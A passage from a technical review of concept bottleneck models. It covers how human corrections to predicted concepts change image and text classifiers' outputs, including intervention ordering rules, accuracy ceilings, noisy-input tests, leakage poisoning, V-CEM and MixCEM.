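They set β to 1 in their experiments and updated only the part of the network after the cut, keeping the representation and the probe fixed.

On the artificial data with complete concepts, the fine-tuned network's intervention curve came close to the plain bottleneck's. On the animals and the chest X-rays, the fine-tuned network did better than the bottleneck. It also needed few concept labels. Interventions on the artificial data still had a clear effect when the researchers used 0.5% of the original validation set, about 50 examples. Two other ways of fine-tuning with the same concept labels, training the network to predict the concepts as a second task and supplying the concepts as additional inputs, worked less well or did harm on the artificial data.

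The chest X-ray results agree with those from the knee models, though the method was different. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The probe predicted the concepts about equally well in the network before and after fine-tuning (0.743 and 0.744), as expected, because the representation had not changed. The plain bottleneck model also scored 0.744. Without corrections, the ordinary network scored 0.789 on the label, the bottleneck 0.765 and the fine-tuned network 0.808. So on this measure the concepts could be read from the ordinary network about as well as from the other two, and it predicted the label better than the bottleneck, but corrections did not improve its predictions.

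Fine-tuning also made the predicted probabilities more reliable on these X-rays. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, fell from 0.444 to 0.314. On CIFAR-10, however, the AUROC for label prediction fell from 0.879 to 0.873.

The gains in intervenability call for some caution because fine-tuning trained the networks on the same kind of edit that the test used. The test images were new, but the fine-tuning used a single fixed strategy for choosing edits. The results show that a network can learn to use concept values it did not use before, but they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to other kinds of edit.

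Laguna and colleagues also point out that a good network need not be intervenable. If the concepts do not help predict the label, a well-trained network should ignore them, and its intervenability should be low. They suspect that the ordinary network for chest X-rays may not rely strongly on the listed findings.

### Which concepts to correct first

An intervention curve also depends on the order in which concepts are corrected. Shin and colleagues compared six rules for choosing which concept to correct next. In the table, a run is one forward or backward pass through the label predictor, and k is the number of concepts.

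| Rule | Which concept comes first | Runs of the label predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 1 |
| Concept uncertainty | The one whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5 | 1 |
| Concept error | The one whose prediction is furthest from the true value | 1 |
| Contribution | The one with the most influence on the current label scores | 3 |
| Expected change | The one whose correction should change the label probabilities most | 2k + 2 |
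| Expected certainty | The one whose correction should make the label prediction most certain | 2k + 2 |

The concept-error rule did extremely well, but nobody can use it in practice because it requires the true concept values in advance, while the other rules use only what the model has computed. It is useful as a reference for how much a better choice of concepts could achieve.

On the bird data, correcting concepts in random order took 43 corrections to halve the task error, while correcting the most uncertain concepts first took 12. For the same number of corrections, the error could differ by more than a factor of ten. The model was the same in each comparison, so the difference comes entirely from the tester's choices. It is much larger than many reported differences between models. Intervention curves from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless both papers used the same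 rule for choosing concepts.

The advantage was smaller when the tester corrected whole groups. Random choice then halved the error after 11 of the 28 groups, and the uncertainty rule after 7. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin images with medical concepts, the expected-change rule did best, but its lead over random choice was modest. There was also less to gain, because about 29% of the predictions were still wrong after every concept was set to its true value, whereas on the birds the error fell to zero. The best rule varied with the data and the training method. For example, the expected-certainty rule did worse than random choice in sequentially and jointly trained models.

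Some rules look only at the encoder and others at the label predictor as well. Imagine that the toy classifier had a fourth concept, "long tail", with a predicted probability of 0.52 and a weight of zero for every species. The uncertainty rule would correct it first, and nothing would happen. Skirzyński and colleagues use a score that avoids this:

score = q × (1 − q) × |label probability with the concept set to 1 − label probability with it set to 0| ÷ cost of checking the concept

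Here q is the predicted probability of the concept. The product q × (1 − q) is largest when the encoder is undecided, and the difference in the middle is zero for a concept that the label predictor ignores. For "red breast", setting the value to 1 gives the scarlet tanager about 65% and setting it to 0 gives it about 11%, so with a cost of 1 the score is 0.83 × 0.17 × 0.54, or about 0.08. "Long tail" scores zero, and the procedure stops when no unchecked concept would change the label probability. A curve produced this way shows what the model can do for a user who asks about the right concepts. It gives little information about the concepts that the procedure never selected, which would also have to be tested to find out whether the label depends on every concept.

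The order of corrections can determine whether they help. In *TRACE*, when the tester corrected high-impact concepts first, the score rose sharply over roughly the first five corrections and then levelled off. When the order was random, the score fell below its uncorrected level after more than two corrections. The model's concepts include tumour measurements, the percentage changes computed from them, and flags that mark when a change passes a threshold. Correcting a measurement but not the flag that depends on it can leave the model with a contradictory description of the patient. The model therefore meets a steady-improvement definition of intervenability when the tester corrects high-impact concepts first, but not when the order is random.

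However, even with a good rule for choosing concepts, corrections do not help every model. *SL-CBM* (2026) tested three models on the bird data, choosing concepts at random and by several of the rules from Shin and colleagues, and overall only one of the three benefited from corrections.

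## Why correcting concepts on in-distribution data changes few predictions

Most of these experiments corrected concepts on test data from the same source as the training data. De Santis and colleagues argue that this is a poor way to measure intervenability, because in-distribution concept predictions "are often already correct". If the encoder already gives a scarlet tanager the value 1 for "red breast", setting that value to 1 changes nothing, even if the model's species prediction depends almost entirely on that concept. Such corrections are therefore unlikely to produce a counterfactual prediction. They say the problem is worse in models with concept embeddings, where part of the label prediction depends on the input rather than on the concept values. They therefore test their models on noisy inputs, where the encoder makes more mistakes.

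When a model's concepts are already correct, there is necessarily nothing to correct, which limits the test for every kind of model. Reliance on the input also weakens the response to corrections, but how much it does so has to be measured.

### A ceiling on what corrections can change

Consider a model whose label predictor receives hard concept values, 0 or 1, and a tester who sets every concept to its true value. If the encoder got every concept right for an image, the list of values after the edit is identical to the list before it. The label predictor receives the same input twice and returns the same label. Only images with at least one wrong concept can change their label, so:

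responsiveness = share of images with a wrong concept × share of those images whose label changes

The first factor depends on how accurate the encoder is and how hard the test images are. The second depends on how the label predictor uses the concepts, and this is the factor the tester wants to know. A low product could be due to either factor.

The change in accuracy, up or down, can't exceed the share of images with a wrong concept either. Gains have a further limit, since a correction can only repair a label that was wrong to begin with:

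accuracy gain ≤ the smaller of the share of images with a wrong concept and the share with a wrong label

Correcting concepts can fix an image's prediction only if the image has both a wrong concept and a wrong predicted label. Such images are usually fewer than those with a wrong concept or those with a wrong label. When all the concepts are right and the label is still wrong, the fault lies in the label predictor or the concept set, and no concept correction can fix it.

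Suppose an encoder predicts five concepts for each test image and gets each concept wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so only about 4.9% of the images have anything to correct. Correcting the concepts changes model A's label on 30% of those images and model B's on 15%. If the encoder instead gets each concept wrong 30% of the time, the chance that all five are right falls to 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and about 83% of the images have something to correct.

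| | Each concept wrong 1% of the time | Each concept wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a wrong concept | 490 | 8,319 |
| Labels that change in model A | 147 | 2,496 |
| Labels that change in model B | 74 | 1,248 |
| Gap between A and B | 0.7 points | 12.5 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.15 points | 0.54 points |

The standard error is how much the gap would typically vary between test samples of this size, assuming the two models' changes are independent. With 10,000 images, even the small gap is about five standard errors, so a tester could tell the models apart by counting changed labels. With 1,000 images, the standard error grows to about 0.47 points, and the small gap could easily be due to chance, while the large gap would still be about seven standard errors.

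Comparing accuracies is less precise than counting changed labels. Suppose every change is an improvement and both models end up with an accuracy near 70%. If each model is tested on a separate sample of 10,000 images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.65 points, nearly as large as the gap itself. Accuracy also varies between training runs. On IMDB film reviews, the label accuracy of one of De Santis and colleagues' plain models had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over three runs. When errors are rare, in-distribution corrections can therefore distinguish two models only with a large test set and a measure that isolates the effect of the edits.

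Real encoder errors are not independent, since poor light can make the encoder get all five concepts wrong in the same photograph. In the first case, the share of images with at least one wrong concept would be 1% if the errors always coincided and 5% if no image had more than one. In general, this share lies between the average error rate of the concepts and that rate multiplied by the number of concepts.

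### Where rare errors explain the result and where they don't

De Santis and colleagues also corrected concepts on clean data from five datasets, so we can check their explanation against their own results. MNIST Even/Odd asks whether a handwritten digit is even, and MNIST Addition shows two digits side by side and asks for their sum. The concepts in both are the digits. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, CEBaB contains short restaurant reviews, and IMDB contains film reviews. The researchers corrected wrong concept values at random, raising the probability of correction from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for a plain bottleneck with a two-layer label predictor.

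| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Inputs with a wrong concept, at least | Label accuracy before corrections | Effect of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Even/Odd | 99.5% | 0.5% | 98.8% | Little change |
| MNIST Addition | 95.1% | 4.9% | 68.6% | Steady rise |
| CelebA | 82.9% | 17.1% | 51.0% | Slight fall |
| CEBaB | 80.8% | 19.2% | 72.5% | Slight fall |
| IMDB | 84.5% | 15.5% | 86.5% | Little change |

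De Santis and colleagues do not state how they calculated concept accuracy. If they averaged it over concepts, the share of inputs with a wrong concept is at least as large as the error rate. If they reported the share of inputs with every concept right, the share with a wrong concept equals the error rate. The minimums in the table hold in both cases.

The rarity of errors is a good explanation for why correcting concepts changes few predictions on MNIST Even/Odd. The encoder makes almost no mistakes, and only 1.2% of the predicted labels are wrong, so corrections can raise accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

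On MNIST Addition, accuracy rose in proportion to the probability of a correction in every model tested, although concept accuracy was 95%. The number of concepts probably explains this. If each of the ten possible digits at each of the two positions is a separate yes-or-no concept, there are 20 concepts, and a 5% error rate means an average of one wrong value per image. An encoder that predicted "no" for every concept would score 90%, because 18 of the 20 true values are "no". To judge from average concept accuracy how much there is to correct, one therefore also needs to know how many concepts there are and how often each is present.

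Rare concept errors cannot explain the results on CelebA and CEBaB. At least 17% of the CelebA photographs and 19% of the CEBaB reviews had a wrong concept. If these figures are averages across concepts and the errors were independent, about 73% of the photographs, which have seven concepts each, and 57% of the reviews, which have four, had at least one wrong. Many predicted labels were also wrong, 49% on CelebA and 27% on CEBaB, yet correcting the concepts made both plain models slightly worse. IMDB also had more to correct than its flat result would suggest.

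De Santis and colleagues attribute the stable results to high concept accuracy and the declines to lower concept accuracy on CelebA and CEBaB. The second explanation is incomplete because, by the ceiling argument, a less accurate encoder leaves more room for corrections to help, so something else must have made them harmful. The decline on CEBaB is also weak evidence of harm, because the label accuracy of the two plain models there had standard deviations of 3.5 and 5.9 points between training runs. The decline on CelebA is harder to dismiss as noise, because the standard deviations there were 0.2 and 0.5 points.

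### Other reasons for a weak or harmful response

Corrections plausibly change few predictions in concept embedding models because these models rely on the input. On CelebA, the concept embedding model predicted 64.5% of the labels correctly, nearly the same as an ordinary network (64.7%) and over 13 points more than either plain model. The extra accuracy presumably comes from information about the photograph in the concept vectors. A correction leaves much of that information in place, so the label often stays the same. This may also be why corrections did less harm in the embedding models, which De Santis and colleagues describe as more robust to interventions on these datasets. That robustness could be a lack of responsiveness, since a model whose predictions never changed after a correction would have a perfectly flat curve.

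A plain bottleneck has no bypass, so its results need another explanation. One possibility is that the concepts have little to do with the label. De Santis and colleagues' CelebA concepts are "no beard", "young", "attractive", "mouth slightly open", "smiling", "wearing lipstick" and "high cheekbones". The task is to predict whether the person has wavy hair, has black hair and is male. Beards and lipstick help predict sex, but none of the seven concepts describes hair. Correcting "smiling" gives the label predictor almost no useful information.

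*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) used photographs from the same collection for a different task. It made each of the 256 possible combinations of eight attributes a class and supplied six of the attributes as concepts. This concept set is also incomplete, since four classes remain possible once all six concepts are known. But every concept is part of the label's definition, so a wrong concept value usually points to the wrong class. Randomly correcting about a quarter of the concepts raised the model's accuracy by about 10%. The comparison is only suggestive because the model had been trained to respond to corrections, but it fits the idea that the link between concepts and label matters as much as the number of errors.

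Leakage can explain why corrections make predictions worse, whereas an incomplete concept set by itself explains only why they do not help. A correction erases any extra information in a soft value along with the error. For example, a model with no "white belly" concept might give some tanagers 0.4 for "red breast" and some grosbeaks 0.2. The label predictor may use these wrong values to tell the species apart, and correcting both to 1 removes the difference.

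Almudévar and colleagues observed this kind of harm on datasets of everyday objects, birds and animals, where correcting several concepts could increase a plain model's error. They attribute the increase to leaked information. The problem was smaller in two other kinds of model, which compress the concept representation before predicting the label. De Santis and colleagues included random corrections when they trained their plain models, so the declines are less likely to be caused by a lack of training on corrected values.

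Noisy concept labels may also help explain why corrections change few predictions. A tester counts a concept prediction as an error whenever it disagrees with the dataset label, but sometimes the label is wrong and the encoder is right, so the "correction" replaces a true value with a false one. The correct label can also be unclear, either because the concept is subjective, like "attractive", or because the input lacks the information, as when a restaurant review doesn't mention the noise level.

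Skirzyński and colleagues generated their robot pictures and know every true value, so they can show how much the quality of a correction matters. Their plain model classified 83.9% of the robots correctly without corrections and 97.3% after perfect corrections to all concepts. With corrections from an expert it reached only 90.6%, and with those from a language model 87.5%. With the same model and pictures, imperfect corrections therefore removed half to three-quarters of the gain. Nobody has measured how many of the CelebA or CEBaB corrections were wrong in this way, so noisy labels remain a possible but unproven explanation.

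Corrections can also change few predictions because of how the model applies them. Skirzyński and colleagues tested ProbCBM, which replaces an edited concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Its training matches these vectors only to the concept detector, and the "present" and "absent" vectors ended up nearly identical. The label predictor therefore received almost the same input whichever value the tester chose. ProbCBM assigned every robot to the same class, and corrections rarely changed the predicted class, no matter how many errors there were to correct.

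### Birds, where ordinary corrections do help

The bird data is the main counterexample to the claim that in-distribution corrections change little. Galliamov and colleagues tested on 5,794 photographs from CUB, and their plain models predicted about 95.6% of the concept values correctly. That is similar to MNIST Addition, but CUB has 112 concepts, so the average photograph has about five wrong values. If the errors were independent, more than 99% of the photographs would have at least one. The jointly trained plain model with soft values also got 29% of the species wrong, so neither the share of photographs with a wrong concept nor the share with a wrong species kept the possible accuracy gain small.

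Galliamov and colleagues corrected whole concept groups in random order and averaged the results over five repetitions. In the models they had trained to keep less information about the input, accuracy rose with each corrected group. Plain models with hard values started lower and improved slowly at first, but reached high accuracy once most of the groups were corrected. The jointly trained soft model's accuracy curve had pronounced dips in the middle, which they attribute to leakage.

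The reported summary figures do not fit these curves well. With one version of the training method, the soft model classified 72.7% of the photographs correctly before any correction, but its reported average accuracy over the curve is 65.6%. A curve that only rises cannot have an average below its starting point, so the two figures may come from different training runs. The shape of the curves is therefore better evidence than the reported averages.

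*Learning to Receive Help* had already reported gains on CUB in 2023. Its model, IntCEM, is a concept embedding model trained with simulated corrections. The training loss penalizes a wrong label more after those corrections than before them. IntCEM also learns which concepts to select for correction. Before any correction, IntCEM and an ordinary concept embedding model were about equally accurate on CUB's bird images, at 78.0% and 79.0%. After random corrections to about a quarter of the concepts, IntCEM's accuracy had risen by about 10%.

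The researchers then gave the ordinary embedding model an unrealistic advantage by using the true species to choose the most helpful concept to correct at every step. After many corrections, IntCEM was still more accurate, even though its concepts were chosen at random. In-distribution corrections therefore clearly distinguished two models whose initial accuracies differed by only a point. However, IntCEM's concept predictions were slightly less accurate, so part of its larger gain may come from having more to correct.

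*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar gain from adding a fixed amount to the value of every concept labelled as present, rather than overwriting the values. Species accuracy on CUB rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits corrected 60.7% of the wrong predictions and spoiled 9.9% of the right ones. On 5,794 photographs, that is about 828 corrections and 440 new errors. The edits therefore changed at least 22% of the predictions, a much stronger response than the 6.7-point gain in accuracy suggests.

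Corrections work on CUB partly because its concept labels are set for the whole species. If a tanager's breast is hidden behind a branch, the "true" value is still that of its species, so the correction adds information about the class label that was not in the photograph. In CelebA, by contrast, the concept labels describe individual pictures. *SL-CBM* cites CUB's large number of concepts as the reason for running its intervention experiments there. Corrections made two of the models tested less accurate and helped the rest.

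The ceiling also explains why many intervention curves on CUB rise slowly at first. Nearly every photograph has at least one mispredicted concept, but a randomly chosen concept is wrong only about 4.4% of the time. With hard values, the first random correction therefore changes nothing for about 95.6% of photographs. Correcting a group of four concepts fixes at least one error in about 16% of photographs, if errors are independent. Choosing the most uncertain concepts first, as Shin and colleagues did, helps partly because those concepts are more likely to be wrong.

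### Edits to values that were already right

The ceiling holds for hard values, but with soft values, a correction can change the input to the label predictor even when the encoder was right. In the toy example, "red breast" was already a correct "yes" at 0.83, but raising it to 1 made the classifier more confident that the bird was a scarlet tanager.

In other cases, correcting a concept that is already on the right side of 0.5 can change the label. Suppose training had given the crow a constant of 3 instead of 2, and the encoder outputs 0.7 for "red breast", 0.91 for "black wings" and 0.12 for "white belly". All three values are on the right side of 0.5. The tanager scores 2.98 and the crow 3.18, so the model predicts a crow. If the tester sets "red breast" to 1, the tanager scores 3.58 and the crow 2.58, so the model correctly predicts a tanager. A tester who only counted wrong concepts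 would have found none in this photograph and concluded that no correction could change the prediction.

For soft models, the share of images with a wrong concept limits how many predictions can change only if the tester edits only the wrong values, as De Santis and colleagues did. If the tester overwrites every selected concept, as is usual in the bird experiments, the result combines the effect of correcting errors with the effect of making correct values more extreme. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* raises the value of every concept that is present, so it also changes many values that were not wrong.

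Sharpening removes the encoder's uncertainty, which can help a label predictor trained on true values, but it can also harm predictions by removing whatever information the label predictor had learned to extract from the exact number. Galliamov and colleagues think that updates to soft values can add noise, and they point out that, after enough corrections, true hard values override the encoder's errors. This suggests another possible cause of the dips in the soft model's curve. Halfway through a series of corrections, the label predictor receives some values that are exactly "yes" or "no" and others that still carry leaked information, and it may have seen few such mixtures in training.

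### Which errors a test gets to correct

An in-distribution test corrects only the mistakes that the encoder makes. These tend to occur in difficult images, where several concepts are wrong at once and correcting one may not be enough to change the prediction.

In the original toy classifier, suppose a clear photograph of a scarlet tanager has concept values of 0.2, 0.91 and 0.12. The model predicts a crow, and correcting "red breast" changes the prediction to a scarlet tanager. A dark photograph of the same bird might have values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, because the encoder misses the black wings as well. The model again predicts a crow, but the same correction now changes the prediction to a summer tanager, which is also wrong. If "red breast" is wrong in 100 of 10,000 photographs and 80 of those are dark, correcting it fixes 20 predictions and raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If all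 100 were clear, it would fix all 100 predictions, even though the label predictor uses "red breast" in exactly the same way.

The bias can also make a model look more responsive to corrections. One task in *Learning to Receive Help* shows twelve handwritten digits and asks whether their sum is at least 30. The first four digits are at most 2, the next four are at most 4, and the last four can be anything up to 9. The last four are harder to recognize because they have more possible values, and they also contribute most to the sum. If the encoder makes most of its errors on those four, the test mostly corrects digits that affect the sum more than a typical digit does.

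Selection also complicates comparisons between models, because each model makes its own errors. A better encoder makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be in the hardest images. It can therefore gain less from corrections than a worse encoder attached to the same label predictor, even per corrected error. In the bird experiments of *Learning to Receive Help*, the models' average concept prediction scores ranged from about 90% to 94%, so testers corrected a different set of mistakes in each model.

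If a model always recognizes black wings, it has no errors on that concept to correct, so corrections can't show whether its species prediction depends on it. Yet the label predictor may well use such a reliable concept most. Wrong-value edits, which *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* uses alongside corrections, can test the concept on the same clean photographs.

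## Testing on corrupted and shifted inputs

Correcting concepts on clean test data gives a weak signal when the encoder makes few mistakes, so some researchers corrupt the inputs to cause more. With enough noise, the encoder gets "red breast" and "black wings" wrong on a photograph of a scarlet tanager. The tester corrects these concepts and checks whether the species prediction recovers. De Santis et al. and Espinosa Zarlenga et al. both found that plain bottleneck models respond well to these corrections and that concept embedding models respond poorly. But noise also damages the bypass, which makes a poor response harder to interpret.

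### Blending the input with noise

De Santis and colleagues mix each test input x with random noise ε:

x′ = (1 − θ)x + θε

Each number in ε is a separate draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise level θ runs from 0, which leaves the input unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with pure noise. If an input value is 0.8 and the matching noise value is −0.6, the model receives 0.52 at θ = 0.2 and 0.1 at θ = 0.5. When the original values also have a standard deviation of 1, signal and noise are equally strong at θ = 0.5.

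At each noise level, the tester corrects wrong concepts at random, raising the probability of correction as in the clean test. This produces one intervention curve per noise level.

De Santis and colleagues used the same five datasets as in their clean test. A frozen pretrained network first turned each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They used ResNet-34 for images and a small language model, all-distilroberta-v1, for reviews. All the concept-based models learned from the same embeddings. They trained each model three times with different random seeds. On clean data, the models' concept accuracies were within about 1.3 points of each other on every dataset, so no model started with many more errors to correct than another.

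They do not specify whether they added the noise to the raw inputs or to the embeddings. For the reviews, they presumably added it to the embeddings, since words cannot be averaged with random numbers. The choice affects how severe a given θ is. If an embedding's values are usually around 0.05, even θ = 0.2 will overwhelm them, while the same θ might barely change an image. Noise levels are therefore hard to compare between datasets, although models tested on the same dataset received the same noise.

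The plain bottlenecks responded to corrections on noisy inputs, but the concept embedding model barely did. V-CEM, which De Santis and colleagues designed for this situation, responded much like the plain models. ProbCBM, which also represents concepts as vectors, responded less than V-CEM on every dataset except IMDB. These results are accuracy curves with no summary figure for each model, so they support a ranking of the designs better than an estimate of the size of the differences between them.

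### Keeping concept vectors close to two constants

V-CEM replaces a corrected concept's vector with a constant, so noise can no longer reach the label predictor through that concept. However, the label predictor must also be able to use the constant, and the vectors of uncorrected concepts still depend on the input. V-CEM's training addresses both problems by keeping the ordinary vectors close to the constants.

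For each concept, V-CEM computes an average vector from the input, together with a variance for each number in it, and draws the vector it passes on at random from that distribution. During training, a penalty compares this distribution with one that has a variance of 1 and is centred on the constant for "present" or "absent":

penalty = ½ × [squared distance from the average vector to the constant + sum of (variance − 1 − log variance)]

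When every variance is 1, the sum is zero and the distance determines the penalty. Suppose the constant for "red breast present" is (0.8, 0.4). A tanager whose average vector is (0.9, 0.3) has a penalty of 0.01, and one whose average vector is (0.2, 1.2) has a penalty of 0.5. The penalty discourages large deviations but still allows some variation between photographs, which the label predictor can use when concepts are missing.

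The full training loss is the average concept loss, plus 0.1 times the label loss, plus 0.05 times the penalty. When De Santis and colleagues set the penalty weight to zero, V-CEM behaved like an ordinary embedding model, with good accuracy on clean data and a weak response to corrections. Larger weights strengthened the response on noisy inputs but reduced clean accuracy, making the model more like a plain bottleneck. This suggests that inserting a constant is not enough unless the label predictor has learned from similar vectors.

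A weight of 0.05 reduced accuracy on clean inputs only slightly or not at all. On average over the five datasets, V-CEM classified 80.8% of the inputs correctly, compared with 80.0% for the ordinary embedding model and 75.5% for the plain model with a two-layer label predictor. The plain, embedding and V-CEM models all trained with random corrections at the same rate, a probability of 0.25 per concept, so how often they were corrected in training does not explain why V-CEM responded better than the embedding model.

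### Measuring how tightly the vectors cluster

To explain the difference, De Santis and colleagues measured how compact the concept vectors are. For each concept, they divide the test inputs into those for which the model predicts "present" and those for which it predicts "absent". They then compare two average distances:

cohesiveness = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

Here a is the average distance between vectors in the same group, and b is the average distance to vectors in the other group. If a is 0.5 and b is 2, the score is 0.75. A score near 1 means the groups form two tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means vectors in the same group are about as far apart as vectors in different groups. The final score is the average over both groups and all concepts.

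| Model | MNIST Even/Odd | MNIST Addition | CelebA | CEBaB | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck, two-layer label predictor | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| ProbCBM | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| V-CEM | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

V-CEM scores higher than the other two vector-based models on every dataset. It closes at least two-thirds of the gap between the embedding model and the plain bottleneck on four of the five datasets, but less than a quarter on CelebA. The claim that V-CEM's vectors are about as cohesive as a plain model's values therefore does not hold on CelebA.

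De Santis and colleagues expect models with higher scores to respond better to corrections on noisy inputs. The overall ranking fits, except on IMDB, where ProbCBM responded more than V-CEM despite its lower score (0.50 against 0.67). The score also depends on how confident the encoder is. A plain model represents each concept with one number, and its score falls if that number is often close to 0.5. This is probably why the plain model scores 0.99 on the digits but 0.72 on CelebA, although it has no bypass on either. Because inputs are grouped by the model's own predictions, a model could also score well with tight clusters that contain many misclassified inputs.

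### Leakage poisoning

Without corrections, the two designs do not clearly differ in accuracy on shifted inputs. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, applied seven kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and fog, to the CUB bird photographs. On average, a jointly trained plain model classified 63.4% of the corrupted photographs correctly, a concept embedding model 63.6% and an ordinary network 63.3%. They also trained models on birds with coloured backgrounds that matched the species 80% of the time, and tested them on birds whose backgrounds matched only 30% of the time. The plain model scored 32.9% and the embedding model 34.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. They weighted the embedding model's concept loss much less than its designers had, which they acknowledge may have skewed its results.

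The designs behave differently once a tester starts correcting concepts. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected concepts in six tasks. Two used CUB, one with all 112 concepts and one with 22. Two used Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), one with all 85 concepts and one with 9, including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce". The others were CIFAR-10 and a face task from CelebA. They corrupted the test images with salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random colour values to their maximum or to zero. In the main experiments, this affected at most 10% of the values. An appendix gives the default as 0.1%, which is probably a mistake, because such light noise could hardly have reduced accuracy as much as the paper reports.

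The table shows three of their models on CUB. The post-hoc bottleneck starts from an ordinary trained network, finds a direction in its internal values for each concept, and predicts the species from those directions. The model in the last row adds a bypass from the internal values to the label.

| Model | Clean, nothing corrected | Noisy, nothing corrected | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
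|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 71.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 69.0% | 3.8% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with bypass | 71.8% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

Noise ruined all three models' predictions. Once the tester had corrected every concept, both models without a bypass were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. The model with a bypass was still 38 points less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. The two post-hoc models make a good comparison because they predicted the concepts about equally well and differed mainly in the bypass. On clean images, the bypass added about 5 points of accuracy after all corrections.

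Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning. The bypass helps on inputs like the training data, but on corrupted inputs it produces values unlike any the label predictor was trained on, and correcting the concepts does not remove them.

In a concept embedding model, the poisoned values are inside the concept vectors. In the earlier example, the active vector for "red breast" on a clean photograph of a tanager was (0.9, 0.3). On a noisy copy, the encoder might instead compute (−0.6, 1.5) and estimate a probability of 0.3. If a user correctly sets the probability to 1, the model passes (−0.6, 1.5) in full to the label predictor, which has never learned to associate that vector with a red breast.

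In a two-dimensional map of the embedding model's concept vectors, the vectors for clean and noisy CUB photographs formed separate clusters before any correction and stayed separate after Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected every concept. With all concepts corrected, the model was also much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones.

A plain bottleneck converges because each correction writes in a fixed value. Once every concept is corrected, the label predictor receives the same list for a noisy tanager as for a clean one, so it gives the same answer. That answer can still be wrong. In the two tasks with most concepts removed, plain models that pass on logits became less accurate as the tester corrected more concepts. These models could use leaked information in their logits, and the corrections erased it.

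An incomplete concept set creates a trade-off, because the model needs information from outside the concepts to predict well on clean inputs but has to be able to discard that information when the input is corrupted.

### A minimum accuracy after corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turn the second half of this trade-off into a requirement called bounded intervenability. Suppose a user corrects the concepts in some set S. The model's accuracy should then be at least that of a Bayes classifier, which makes the best possible guess from the true values of those concepts alone:

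accuracy after correcting S ≥ accuracy of the best guess from the true values of S

The requirement applies to every set S and any source of test inputs, including corrupted ones. A user who knows these facts could reach the accuracy on the right-hand side without the image, so a model that falls below that accuracy has made the user's information less useful.

Suppose the four species in the toy classifier are equally common. With no concepts known, the best guess is right 25% of the time. Knowing whether the breast is red identifies the crow but doesn't distinguish the other three species, so accuracy rises to 50%. Adding "black wings" also identifies the summer tanager and raises accuracy to 75%, and adding "white belly" raises it to 100%. On a plot of the intervention curve, these four values form a reference line that the model's accuracy should never fall below.

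With 112 concepts, there are too many possible sets of known concepts to train a separate classifier for each. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead trained one small network on true concept values and randomly hid a quarter of them in each example by setting them to 0.5. At test time, they hid all the values that the user had not yet corrected. If they hid each concept independently with a probability of 25% during training, the network almost never trained on an example with more than half of the concepts hidden. The left side of the plot depends on such examples, so the true reference line could be higher there, and the requirement may be too easy to meet when few concepts are known.

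A plain bottleneck can also fall below the line before the user has corrected every concept. The Bayes classifier ignores the uncorrected concepts, but the bottleneck still uses the encoder's wrong values for them. For example, if the user corrects the breast color to red in a noisy image of a tanager, a false "white belly" would still push the bottleneck toward predicting a grosbeak.

Bounded intervenability sets a minimum accuracy but does not require the model to use the concepts. An ordinary network that stayed 90% accurate under noise and ignored all corrections would be above the reference line for most of the line's length. To learn whether predictions depend on the concepts, a tester still has to look at how much the predictions change after corrections.

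### A bypass that closes when the encoder is unsure

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed MixCEM to meet the requirement without giving up the bypass. Like V-CEM, it learns two constant vectors per concept. It also computes a residual vector from the input for each constant, which carries the extra information, and scales it by how certain the encoder is about the concept:

concept vector = constant vector + (1 − H(p)) × residual vector

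H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probability p, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches 1 when p is 0.5:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The gate passes 92% of the residual at p = 0.99, 34% at p = 0.83, and less than 1% at p = 0.55. MixCEM applies this gate to both the "present" and the "absent" vector and then mixes them by p, as the ordinary embedding model does.

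Suppose the constant for "red breast present" is (0.8, 0.4) and noise has produced a residual of (−1.4, 1.1). If the encoder gives the concept a probability of 0.55, the gated vector is about (0.79, 0.41), so a user who confirms the red breast inserts a vector very close to the constant. If the encoder is confident despite the noise, with p = 0.99, the vector is about (−0.49, 1.41), and most of the residual remains. The gate therefore depends on the encoder becoming less certain as the input gets worse. This happened on CUB, where the encoder's predictions had clearly higher entropy on noisy images than on clean ones. After training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also recalibrate the probabilities to better reflect how often the encoder is right.

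MixCEM's training also randomly removes residuals, so the label predictor learns to work without them. It adds a loss for predicting the label from the constants alone, mixed according to the true concept values. The predictor faces almost the same task when a user corrects every concept on an unreadable image.

Because of the extra loss, MixCEM still improved with corrections when the concept loss had a weight of zero, although its concept predictions got worse. A strong response to corrections is therefore evidence about the label predictor, but it does not guarantee that the encoder recognizes the concepts.

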